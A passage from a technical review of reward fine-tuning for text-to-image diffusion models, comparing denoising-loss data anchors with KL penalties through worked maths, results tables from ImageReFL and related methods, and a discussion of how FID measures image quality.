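where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying a loss by 1,000 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by 1,000, and the step stays the same. A loss weight therefore has an effect only if gradients from another loss enter the same running averages.

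Consider a single weight in the network for which the denoising gradient is always $+1$ and the reward gradient is always $-100$. With $\lambda_r=0.001$, the weighted reward gradient is $-0.1$. The two losses want to move the weight in opposite directions, and the result depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Movement per round, $\lambda_r=0.001$ | Movement per round, $\lambda_r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
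| Sum of losses, one update | $-\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| Alternating updates, shared averages | about $-1.27\eta$ | about $+1.27\eta$ |
| Alternating updates, separate averages | 0 | 0 |

Negative movement lowers the denoising loss, and positive movement raises the reward. In the first row, the total gradient is $1-0.1=0.9$, and Adam turns this steady gradient into a full step of size $\eta$. In the second row, $m$ settles around the mean of $1$ and $-0.1$, which is 0.45, and $v$ settles around the mean of their squares, 0.505. Each of the two updates in a round then moves the weight by about $-0.63\eta$. In the last row, each loss has its own averages, so each produces a full step in its own direction and the steps cancel. Changing the reward weight has no effect there, and only separate learning rates or unequal numbers of updates could change the balance.

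In practice, gradients vary from batch to batch, so the steps are smaller than these, but the rescaling works the same way. Alternating updates that share averages behave much like a weighted sum. If each loss had its own averages, a weight of 0.001 would not make the reward weak compared with the anchor.

Xu and colleagues don't specify the optimiser or whether the two updates share it, so readers can't work out how strong ReFL's anchor is from the published weight. The released trainer uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, with the reward loss alone, so the factor of 0.001 nearly cancels out. It now mainly affects gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length before Adam uses it, because smaller gradients are clipped less often.

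### ImageReFL starts from real photographs

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL on the HPS v2.1 reward and saw diversity fall as the reward rose. Faces became more alike across different images, and similar spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. For this ReFL training, they used only the captions from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs. The denoising loss also needs images, so they apparently left it out. They also used a learning rate 30 times that of Xu and colleagues and trained for 20 epochs instead of one, so the missing denoising loss is only one possible reason for the fall in diversity.

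Sorokin and colleagues trace the damage to the early sampling steps, where composition, background and human pose mostly take shape. Later steps fill in detail. ReFL computes gradients only for a late step, but the same network performs every step, so each update also changes the early ones. Because training generates every image from pure noise with the fine-tuned network, early changes that increase the reward can build up.

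ImageReFL's first remedy, "combined generation", requires no new training. The base model performs the early steps and the fine-tuned model performs the rest. A later switch keeps more variety but leaves the fine-tuned model fewer steps in which to raise the reward. An ordinary ReFL model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 had to perform at least 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images, so it still influenced much of the composition.

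ImageReFL trains a model to achieve the same improvement in fewer steps. It takes a real photograph $x_0$ with caption $c$ and adds noise up to an intermediate level $t'$. The current model then removes the noise, with gradients kept only for the final step, and the reward model scores the result. In effect, the model learns to turn a partly noised photograph into an image that scores higher. The composition comes from the photograph, so the reward has less influence on it.

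On these steps, the training loss combines the reward with a data anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}=-10^{-3}\,R\big(F_\theta(x_{t'},t',c),\,c\big)+10^{-5}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t'},t',c)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_{t'}$ is the noisy photograph, $F_\theta$ is the sampling process from that point on, and $R$ is the reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The anchor uses the same photograph, noise and noise level as the reward, so the two terms can conflict directly. The anchor trains the network to recover the photograph, while the reward trains it to produce something that scores higher. ReFL computes the two terms on different captions, so they never conflict over the same picture.

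After every three of these steps, the algorithm performs one ordinary ReFL step that starts from pure noise. Sorokin and colleagues include this step to keep the model compatible with the earlier part of sampling and to prevent it from specialising too much in the last steps. They report that training on partly noised photographs with the reward alone led to severe overfitting and poorer images, so they added both the denoising loss and the ReFL steps. They give no figures for the reward-only version or for a version with only one of the two additions.

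### How much comes from switching models

Sorokin and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger successor, with HPS v2.1 and PickScore as training rewards. The table compares plain ReFL, the same ReFL model with a switch from the base model, and ImageReFL, which also uses a switch. DINO diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ. Higher DINO diversity and lower FID are better.

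| Base model, training reward | Method | Training reward score | ImageReward | FID | DINO diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPS | ReFL | 37.80 | 1.163 | 48.4 | 0.172 |
| | ReFL with switch | 36.83 | 1.070 | 39.8 | 0.220 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.178 | 39.9 | 0.220 |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | ReFL | 23.55 | 0.877 | 47.0 | 0.179 |
| | ReFL with switch | 23.45 | 0.850 | 40.8 | 0.219 |
| | ImageReFL | 23.54 | 0.960 | 37.8 | 0.217 |
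| SDXL, HPS | ReFL | 39.31 | 1.475 | 45.3 | 0.153 |
| | ReFL with switch | 37.02 | 1.445 | 29.0 | 0.232 |
| | ImageReFL | 37.00 | 1.519 | 31.7 | 0.212 |
| SDXL, PickScore | ReFL | 24.71 | 1.382 | 47.0 | 0.122 |
| | ReFL with switch | 24.45 | 1.357 | 34.8 | 0.217 |
| | ImageReFL | 24.60 | 1.423 | 35.1 | 0.209 |

ImageReFL improves FID and diversity over plain ReFL in all four settings, usually with a small drop in the training reward. But plain ReFL with model switching, which doesn't change training, produces at least as much diversity as ImageReFL in every setting. It also produces the full FID improvement in three settings and about two thirds of it in the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore. For SDXL with HPS, its FID and diversity are clearly better than ImageReFL's.

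The new training gives a higher reward at a similar level of variety. ImageReFL scores 0.07 to 0.11 higher than ReFL with a switch on ImageReward, which neither method used in training. This gap is several times the reported error of 0.018. ImageReFL also uses the fine-tuned model for fewer of the 40 steps, 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 for SDXL, against 30 and 20 for ReFL with a switch. The two methods therefore differ in the switching point as well as in training.

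These results do not isolate the effect of the denoising loss. ImageReFL's training differs from ReFL's in four ways: it starts from photographs, adds the denoising loss, mixes two kinds of step and runs for 40 epochs instead of 20. Any of these could explain the higher reward. A run with the denoising loss's weight set to zero and everything else unchanged would show what the loss contributes, but Sorokin and colleagues do not report one.

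Two details of the set-up complicate the comparison further. The first is that FID was measured against COCO photographs, and ImageReFL also trained on COCO photographs, which could make its images look more like the reference set without making them better in general. ReFL with a switch trained only on the captions and did about as well or better in three of the four settings, so training on the photographs cannot have given ImageReFL a large advantage there, but it might explain the fourth result. The second is that the base model used classifier-free guidance, because its images are much worse without it, while the fine-tuned models did best without it. Switching therefore adds guidance to the early steps as well as changing the weights. This may help explain why switching improved the match between image and prompt, with CLIP score on SDXL rising from 32.0 to 33.7 after HPS training.

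A third approach, AIG, also changes only how an existing ReFL model generates images. It raised DINO diversity to between 0.206 and 0.233, similar to ImageReFL, but gave lower ImageReward scores and worse FID than ImageReFL in every setting. For SDXL with PickScore, diversity rose from 0.122 to 0.206 while FID fell only from 47.0 to 46.5, so a method can restore variety among the images for one prompt while the images as a whole remain far from real photographs.

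Sorokin and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare rows of images from ImageReFL and plain ReFL, and collected 4,800 votes in the whole study. ImageReFL won between 68.5% and 77.3% of comparisons on diversity and between 51.8% and 70.7% on agreement with the prompt. On visual appeal, it won about 69% to 73% in three settings but only 45.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPS. The published votes do not compare ImageReFL to ReFL with a switch, so they do not show whether people notice the benefit of the new training.

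Switching models requires the system to keep two sets of weights available whenever it generates an image. A data anchor affects only training and leaves a single model. It would be more convenient for large models if it could produce the same variety without a switch, but the results tables include no ImageReFL run in which the fine-tuned model performs all 40 steps.

### Reward-gradient methods without the loss

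Many reward-gradient methods omit the denoising loss. *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes four reward-gradient methods in a single algorithm: ReFL, Clark and colleagues' DRaFT, a similar method called AlignProp, and the paper's own DRTune. The four differ in which sampling steps receive gradients and whether sampling stops early. The algorithm uses only the reward gradient, so it leaves out the denoising loss that the original ReFL includes.

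DRTune trains on about five equally spaced steps, deliberately including the early ones that Sorokin and colleagues try to leave alone. It blocks the gradient through the network's input at each step, which avoids the exploding gradients that Clark and colleagues met. This makes it a strong optimiser. After two hours of training on four processors, it reached an HPS v2.1 score of 40.63, against 39.43 for the better of two ReFL versions. It also learned to make images symmetrical, which the other methods failed to do because symmetry depends on the overall layout.

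Wu and colleagues did not report FID, because their aim was to maximise a given reward. They acknowledge that rewards computed by a neural network are very likely to lead to hacking. When they fine-tuned SDXL on HPS v2.1, they guarded against this by stopping training early, after 1,900 updates, and they suggest exploring regularisation. They also trained the change to the network as a separate set of small matrices (LoRA) and applied it at 70% strength when generating images, which moves the model part of the way back towards the base model, much like the weight averaging that Lin and colleagues tested in language models. People preferred the result to SDXL in 69% of comparisons. The advantage was smallest on photographs, where Wu and colleagues suspect a bias in the reward model.

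Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use real images but no denoising loss in *UniFL*. They blame the distorted objects that ordinary diffusion models produce on training with that loss alone, because it compares latents value by value and gives no direct signal about an object's structure. UniFL adds noise to a COCO photograph and has the model remove it, as ImageReFL later did. A segmentation network then outlines each object in the result, and the loss measures how far these outlines differ from those that people drew on the original photograph.

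Separate reward models for colour, layout, lighting and detail supply the rest of the training signal, and each reward is capped, as in ReFL's code. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen prompts led to rapid overfitting, so they selected 100,000 varied ones. In a second stage, which teaches the model to generate images in fewer steps, another reward model learns to distinguish real images from generated ones while the generator learns to raise that model's score. The photograph in UniFL's first stage mainly constrains the shapes in the image, so colour and lighting can change in response to the reward, whereas the denoising loss also constrains the qualities that the reward is supposed to improve.

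## What the added loss penalises, and how a KL penalty differs

In practice, a data anchor and a KL penalty are both squared errors in a network's predictions, and under some conditions they are nearly the same. But they favour different distributions when training runs to convergence, and each leaves a different kind of image unconstrained.

### From denoising error to forward KL

The link between the denoising loss and forward KL comes from comparing two ways to produce a path, a sequence of images $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T$ running from a clean image to pure noise. The noising process takes a training image and adds a little noise at each step. The denoising process starts from pure noise $x_T$ and uses the network to step backwards. Leaving captions out of the notation, the two path distributions are

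$$q(x_{0:T})=p_{\text{data}}(x_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(x_t\,|\,x_{t-1}),\qquad p_\theta(x_{0:T})=p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t)$$

The forward KL between them is the average of $\log q-\log p_\theta$ over noising paths. Ho and colleagues give the steps that turn it into a denoising loss:

1. Bayes' rule rewrites each noising step as a backward step $q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)$. This is the distribution of the slightly cleaner image, given both the noisier image and the clean original. The factors left over cancel in pairs along the path.
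2. Two terms do not depend on the network and go into a constant $C$: one for the data themselves, and one for the small difference between $x_T$ and pure noise. With $b_t$ for the backward step in item 1 and $b_t^\theta$ for the network's own step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, this leaves
$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_\theta)=C+\sum_{t\ge2}\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathrm{KL}\big(b_t\,\|\,b_t^\theta\big)-\mathbb{E}_q\log p_\theta(x_0|x_1)$$
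3. Both distributions inside each KL term are Gaussian with fixed variances. Their divergence is then the squared distance between their means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$, plus a constant. Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the network's step.
4. The mean of the true backward step is $\big(x_t-\tfrac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon\big)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. The network's mean has the same form, with the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in place of $\epsilon$. Subtracting one from the other removes $x_t$ and leaves only the error in the noise.

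The last term in item 2 gives another squared error of the same kind, so the result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_\theta)=C'+\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{2\alpha_t}\cdot\frac{(\beta_t/\sigma_t)^2}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

In these formulas, $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ adds, $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$.

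This equality concerns whole paths, but users care only about the finished image. *From Score Approximation to Distribution Approximation in Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the KL divergence between finished images can't exceed the divergence between paths. The difference is the average divergence between the noising and denoising paths that share the same finished image. The weighted denoising loss is therefore an upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)$, up to a constant, and it also penalises a network that produces the right distribution of images through different paths. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) proves the same bound for noise added continuously instead of in steps, and calls the required weights "likelihood weighting".

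### What changes when the weights go

Standard training replaces every $w_t$ with 1. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule and $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the true weight is 0.50 at noise level 1, 0.010 at level 100 and 0.005 at level 300, then rises to 0.010 at level 1,000. Dropping the weights therefore cuts the influence of the nearly clean images at level 1 by a factor of about 100 relative to level 300. Ho and colleagues wanted this because it focuses training on harder denoising tasks.

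The loss without its weights can still be a likelihood bound, but on images with noise added to them. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023) shows that a loss is equivalent to such a bound if the ratio of its weights to the likelihood weights never falls as the noise increases. Flow matching with uniformly drawn noise levels meets this condition, because its ratio is proportional to $t/(1-t)$. Ho and colleagues' loss does not quite meet it, because its ratio, $1/w_t$, peaks somewhat above level 300 and then falls by about half. Stable Diffusion 3 also fails the condition, because it draws middle noise levels more often, so its ratio falls once $t$ passes about 0.84.

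These differences in weighting matter less in ordinary training, because a network able to fit every noise level perfectly would reach the same solution with any positive weights. In reward fine-tuning, the reward pulls the network away from that perfect fit, and the weights determine how heavily each departure is penalised. Changes in fine texture mainly affect predictions at low noise levels, where an unweighted data anchor penalises them much less than forward KL would. This is a drawback for a method meant to preserve detail.

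### Distance from the best possible denoiser

Even a perfect network has a positive denoising loss. For example, a pixel might have a clean value of −1 in half of the training images and +1 in the other half. At the noise level where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, a noisy value of 0 could come from −1 with noise of +1, or from +1 with noise of −1. The best prediction of the noise is the average, 0, and its squared error is 1 in both cases. A network that predicts 0.2 instead has squared errors of 0.64 and 1.44, which average 1.04. The extra 0.04 is the squared distance between 0.2 and the best prediction.

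The same split holds for whole images. Let $\epsilon^*(x_t,t)=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,|\,x_t]$ be the average of the true noise over all training images that could have produced $x_t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon^*\|^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon^*\|^2}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The cross term vanishes because $\epsilon-\epsilon^*$ averages to zero for any given $x_t$. Only the reducible part depends on the network, so only this part acts as a penalty.

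Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimated the irreducible part of the loss for three image collections in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*. They measured the error in the predicted clean image, which is the error in the predicted noise, rescaled. The irreducible part is close to zero at low noise, because one can still tell which original each noisy image came from. It rises quickly beyond a critical noise level that depends on the dataset, and ends at the variance of the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, most of the diffusion models they compared had their largest reducible errors at intermediate noise levels.

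A small percentage rise in the total loss can therefore reflect a large percentage rise in the reducible part. If 95% of a model's loss is irreducible, a 10% rise in the total means the reducible part has tripled.

The split also shows a risk with small anchor sets. The denoiser with the lowest possible loss on a finite set of images reproduces exactly those images. Xu, Luo and colleagues warn that reaching the optimal loss may mean overfitting, and they estimate it for diagnosis, not as a target. Training for long enough with a data anchor of a few thousand images would pull the generator towards memorising them.

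### A KL penalty on real images

The KL penalty has a matching formula. Its denoising steps are Gaussian too, so the reverse KL between the fine-tuned and reference models' paths is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}})_{\text{paths}}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

This is again an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. Passaro and colleagues point out that it penalises changes in the sampling process even when the finished images have the same distribution. They add that the newer methods based on the flow-matching loss weaken the link to reverse KL. Those methods compute the penalty on rollouts with fresh noise added, and they choose the weights by rule of thumb.

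Suppose that the base model is close to the best denoiser for the anchor images, so that $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\approx\epsilon^*$. The reducible part of the data anchor is then approximately $\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, averaged over noised real images. This is the KL penalty's formula applied to other inputs. Some differences remain:

| | KL penalty | Data anchor |
|---|---|---|
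| Noisy images used | The fine-tuned model's own | Real images plus noise |
| Target of the prediction | The reference model's prediction | The true noise, on average $\epsilon^*$ |
| Gradient at the start of fine-tuning | Zero for every image | Random for each image, and on average zero only if the base model is already the best denoiser |

The two penalties have different targets whenever the base model is imperfect or the anchor images differ from its training data. Some of a data anchor's effect may then come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good images rather than from preventing reward hacking.

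Classifier-free guidance adds another difference between the two targets. The denoising loss is lowest for the network's unguided prediction, while a KL penalty can target either the unguided or the guided prediction. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* trains and samples its model without guidance, so it penalises distance from the guided base model. On its own, that penalty would teach the fine-tuned model to imitate guided sampling. A denoising loss on real photographs would pull such a model back towards unguided images.

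The anchor's gradient is also noisier than the KL penalty's. In the one-pixel example, a network that already makes the best prediction, 0, still receives a gradient of +2 or −2 from each training example, and these cancel only on average. A KL penalty against a reference that also predicts 0 gives a gradient of exactly 0 every time. Larger batches reduce the noise in the anchor's gradient but require more computation.

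The squared difference between the fine-tuned and reference models' predictions can be computed on noised real images. This penalty uses the same inputs as the denoising loss and avoids its random target, but it requires keeping the reference model in memory. *Forgetting in Language Models* compared the text equivalents of these two losses on replayed text and found the KL version only slightly better. If the same holds for images, the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of target.

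### Opposite blind spots

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who introduced DDRL in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that a KL penalty fails because it is computed on the fine-tuned model's own half-finished images. As the reward changes the model, these images drift away from anything the reference model saw in training. The reference model still makes predictions for them, but it was never trained to make good ones. If a half-finished image already contains a grid of noise and the reference model would leave it in place, the fine-tuned model can leave it too without being penalised. Ye, Zheng and colleagues add that the divergence at each step can be small while the shift accumulates.

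The second part of this argument needs a qualification, because the exact path divergence adds up the divergence from every step, so a large shift in the finished images can't leave the total small. If the reference model generates a certain kind of image once in a thousand samples, a model that generates nothing else has a reverse KL of at least $\log 1000$, about 6.9, however poor the reference model's predictions are. That may still be a small penalty, since it grows only with the logarithm of rarity and the reward for an exploit can be much larger. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of this kind, that KL regularisation on a policy's actions fails by itself when the errors in the reward have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough.

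A data anchor has reliable targets, because someone added the noise and knows what it was. But it takes its measurements near real images only. Suppose that a fine-tuned model generates images like the data 91% of the time and some entirely new kind of image 9% of the time. If the two kinds do not overlap,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_\theta)=-\log 0.91\approx0.09$$

Forward KL depends only on how much probability the real kinds of image have lost, so it is the same whether the new images are mildly odd photographs or pure static. Reverse KL also depends on what the new images are. In one dimension, let the reference be a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and put the new 9% in a second bell curve of the same width. The reverse KL is about 0.4 when the centres are 4 apart and about 2.6 when they are 8 apart.

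*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) covers reinforcement learning in general. It states that where the reference distribution has no probability at all, the forward KL penalty is zero, and the best policy can put probability there if the reward is high enough.

Suppose two latents of 16,384 numbers each, one for a clean image and one for a version with an unwanted texture, differ by 0.1 in every number. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the best possible test could tell which of the two produced a noisy latent only 74% of the time, so training on the noised clean image also covers many of the states on the way to the textured one. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the two are fully distinguishable, and the anchor gives no direct signal about the textured version. The anchor therefore covers hacks that change layout or overall colour, which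 begin at high noise levels, better than it covers fine textures, which emerge late.

### The distributions at the end of training

Optimal solutions show what each penalty would permit if training went on until nothing improved. Let $q_i$ be the probability of image $i$ in the reference distribution, $p_i$ its probability after fine-tuning, and $r_i$ its reward. With a reverse KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective rearranges into a single divergence:

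$$\sum_i p_ir_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G)+\beta\log\zeta,\qquad G_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\zeta}$$

Here $\zeta$ makes the probabilities $G_i$ sum to 1. The right-hand side is highest when $p=G$, so the best distribution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward.

For forward KL, only the term $\beta\sum_i q_i\log p_i$ depends on $p$. Adding a multiplier $\nu$ for the condition that probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero, gives

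$$r_i+\frac{\beta q_i}{p_i}-\nu=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i=\frac{\beta q_i}{\nu-r_i}$$

The value of $\nu$ is greater than the highest reward, and in general one has to find it numerically. GX-Chen and colleagues derive both solutions, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) makes the same comparison for language models.

An invented example shows the difference. In the data, 69.9% of images are ordinary and have a reward of 0, 30% are good and have a reward of 1, and 0.1% have a defect that the reward model mistakes for excellence and scores at 5. The figures below come from solving the two formulas, not from an experiment:

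| Kind of image | Data | Reverse KL, $\beta=1$ | Forward KL, $\beta=1$ | Forward KL, $\beta=4.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reward 0 | 69.9% | 42.0% | 14.0% | 56.9% |
| Good, reward 1 | 30.0% | 49.0% | 7.5% | 30.5% |
| Defective, reward 5 | 0.1% | 8.9% | 78.5% | 12.6% |
| Mean reward | 0.31 | 0.94 | 4.00 | 0.94 |

At $\beta=1$, defective images dominate under forward KL, but the comparison with reverse KL is unfair because the same $\beta$ restrains the model much less under forward KL. The last column uses a $\beta$ large enough for forward KL to give the same mean reward as reverse KL. Defective images then make up 13% of the output under forward KL and 9% under reverse KL. They still account for about two thirds of the mean reward under forward KL, compared with about half under reverse KL, and forward KL's share of good images has barely moved from 30%.

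The order reverses if the defective images have a reward of 10 instead of 5. At $\beta=1$ they then make up 94% of the output under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. As their reward rises, the exponential in the reverse KL solution eventually gives them a larger share than the fraction in the forward KL solution does.

The result also depends on whether the defect occurs in the data. Suppose that it never does, and that 70% of the images are ordinary and 30% are good. Reverse KL, with the data as its reference, then removes defective images completely. Forward KL still gives them 78.5% of the probability at $\beta=1$ and about 12% at $\beta=4.1$, and excludes them only once $\beta$ reaches about 4.65. Forward KL has this blind spot because training on real images penalises a defect only indirectly, by raising the probability of real images at the defect's expense.

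Forward KL preserves unrewarded variety better. Without defective images and with a weak penalty of $\beta=0.1$, ordinary images fall to 0.01% of the output under reverse KL but still make up 6.8% under forward KL. Lowering $\beta$ reduces their share exponentially under reverse KL and roughly in proportion to $\beta$ under forward KL.

This preservation of variety fits forward KL's reputation for covering the whole distribution, but GX-Chen and colleagues warn against relying on that reputation. Minimising forward KL towards a fixed target does cover that target, but they prove that the gradient of a reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution. How many kinds of image the model still produces depends more on the strength of the penalty, and on how rewards compare with reference probabilities, than on the direction of the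 KL. With the weak penalties in common use, either direction can lead to near collapse. For reverse KL with $\beta=0.001$ and two outputs equally likely under the reference model, they calculate that a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

### DDRL's theorem and its algorithm

Ye, Zheng and colleagues recognise that putting forward KL in place of reverse KL changes the optimum, and they call the result incorrect. Their remedy is to transform the reward. They maximise

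$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[-\exp\Big(-\frac{r(x)-Z}{\beta}\Big)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Here $\tilde p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of noising paths that start from the anchor images, and $Z=\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ is a kind of average reward. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ as before, gives

$$p=\frac{\tilde p_{\text{data}}}{\mu+e^{-(r-Z)/\beta}}$$

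With $\mu=0$ this becomes $\tilde p_{\text{data}}\,e^{(r-Z)/\beta}$. If the average in $Z$ runs over the same images as the anchor, these probabilities sum to 1, so $\mu=0$ satisfies the constraint. The objective is strictly concave, so the solution is unique. The data anchor and the transformed reward together therefore lead to the data distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the paper's Theorem 3.1. A KL penalty gives the same exponential form, but with the reference model instead of the data distribution.

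The transform flattens high rewards. In the three-way example at $\beta=1$, it turns the rewards 0, 1 and 5 into −1.66, −0.61 and −0.01. Moving from an ordinary image to a good one then raises the reward by 1.05, and moving from a good image to a defective one raises it by only 0.60, although the second difference was originally four times the first. Transformed rewards cannot exceed zero, so the transform works much like the cap in ReFL's code.

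DDRL's practical algorithm omits the transform, which Ye, Zheng and colleagues say keeps reward scales consistent and comparable with other methods. It also drops the weights $w_t$ for stability, replaces $Z$ with the rollout group's mean reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so its reward term is an ordinary advantage divided by $\beta$. If that advantage is treated as a fixed reward, the optimum has the form $\beta q/(\nu-r)$, the same form as under the plain substitution that DDRL was meant to avoid.

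This would hardly matter if rewards differed from their mean $\bar r$ by much less than $\beta$, because both formulas would then multiply the data's probabilities by about $1+(r-\bar r)/\beta$. But DDRL's video experiments use $\beta=0.01$. A sample one standard deviation above its group's mean has an advantage of 1, which becomes 100 after division by $\beta$. Restoring the transform at this setting would be difficult, because a sample one standard deviation below the mean would have a transformed reward of $-e^{100}$. Omitting $w_t$ also rescales the anchor, so its strength can't be judged from $\beta$ alone.

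In *SHIFT*, the method for video motion, Ye, Yang and colleagues start from the target $p_{\text{data}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and propose to minimise the forward KL from that target to the model. This would amount to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target, but these can't be drawn directly, so they approximate the target with real clips and weighted rollouts. The derivation weights each rollout by the exponential of its advantage, but the final loss uses the advantage itself. With a fixed reward, the optimum of that loss again has the form $\beta q/(\nu-r)$. However, *SHIFT* retrains its reward model throughout training, so the target changes.

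It is possible to keep the exponential target without computing $Z$. Under a KL penalty, an image's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimal model to its probability under the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z$, which is the same for all images from one prompt. Subtracting each side's average over images for the same prompt cancels this constant. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* trains the model to make the two resulting sides match. It estimates the log-probabilities from denoising losses with all the weights set to 1, so it too departs from the exact theory.

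### What the theory explains about reward hacking

Even in its ideal form, the exponential optimum does not remove hacking. He and colleagues write out the ratio of two images' probabilities under it:

$$\frac{p(x^1)}{p(x^2)}=\frac{q(x^1)}{q(x^2)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x^1)-r(x^2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the reward model wrongly prefers $x^1$, fine-tuning makes $x^1$ relatively more likely, whether $q$ stands for the reference model or for real data. DDRL's theorem can imply less hacking than a KL penalty only where these two distributions differ. For example, real images may contain no grids of noise, while a reference model occasionally generates them. The theorem is then a sound reason to prefer the data. When the anchor images are the reference model's own samples, both methods have the same optimum, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer DDRL. Ye, Zheng and colleagues found that people still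 preferred DDRL to a KL penalty in that setting, so something other than the optimum must explain the result.

Short training is probably part of the explanation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues always trained their video models for fewer than 1,000 iterations, on at most 8,000 different examples. A run this short may stop far from the optimum, so the result depends more on the path from the base model and on the relative sizes of the two gradients. The model may never reach the exotic images that forward KL does not directly penalise.

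The anchor may also affect more than the real images, because the same weights make predictions for real images and for rollouts. An update that adds a grid of noise to rollouts will probably also disturb predictions on noised photographs, and the anchor penalises that disturbance. The formulas for the optima leave out this effect because they treat the probability of every image as separately adjustable. No theorem establishes how far it extends, and a large network might learn to treat real images and rollouts differently, especially if their prompts differ in style, as they did in ReFL.

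Both mechanisms can also help a KL penalty, so neither is enough to show that a data anchor is better. Three runs with the same reward could separate the causes: one with the denoising loss on real images, one with the squared difference from the reference model on those same images, and one with that squared difference on rollouts. A gap between the first two would come from the target and its noise, and a gap between the last two would come from where the penalty is computed. The penalty strengths would need to be adjusted until all three runs reached the same reward, because the same $\beta$ has a different effect in each. Longer runs would also help, because the formulas suggest that an anchor could gradually stop protecting against defects that no anchor image resembles, and a few hundred iterations may be too few to show this.

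## Measuring whether detail and realism survive

To compare a data anchor with a KL penalty, researchers need a measure of image quality other than the training reward. No single measure covers detail, realism and variety, and several common ones favour one of the two methods.

### Fréchet distances for images

FID passes real and generated images through Inception, an older network trained to classify photographs, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. It then fits a many-dimensional bell curve to each set and measures how far apart the two curves are:

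$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean feature vector, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and $r$ and $g$ stand for the reference and generated images. The covariance matrix describes the spread of the features. With only one feature, the distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the reference has a standard deviation of 1, a change of style that moves the mean by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.25. A loss of variety that halves the standard deviation also gives 0.25, so FID alone cannot distinguish the two changes.

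In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. When they compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO photographs, one direction accounted for 24% of FID. It ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject, and the generated images lay nearer the single-subject end. Raising sampling steps from 15 to 50 improved ImageReward but worsened FID, and two thirds of the increase in FID came from this direction. Stronger classifier-free guidance also improved ImageReward and worsened FID.

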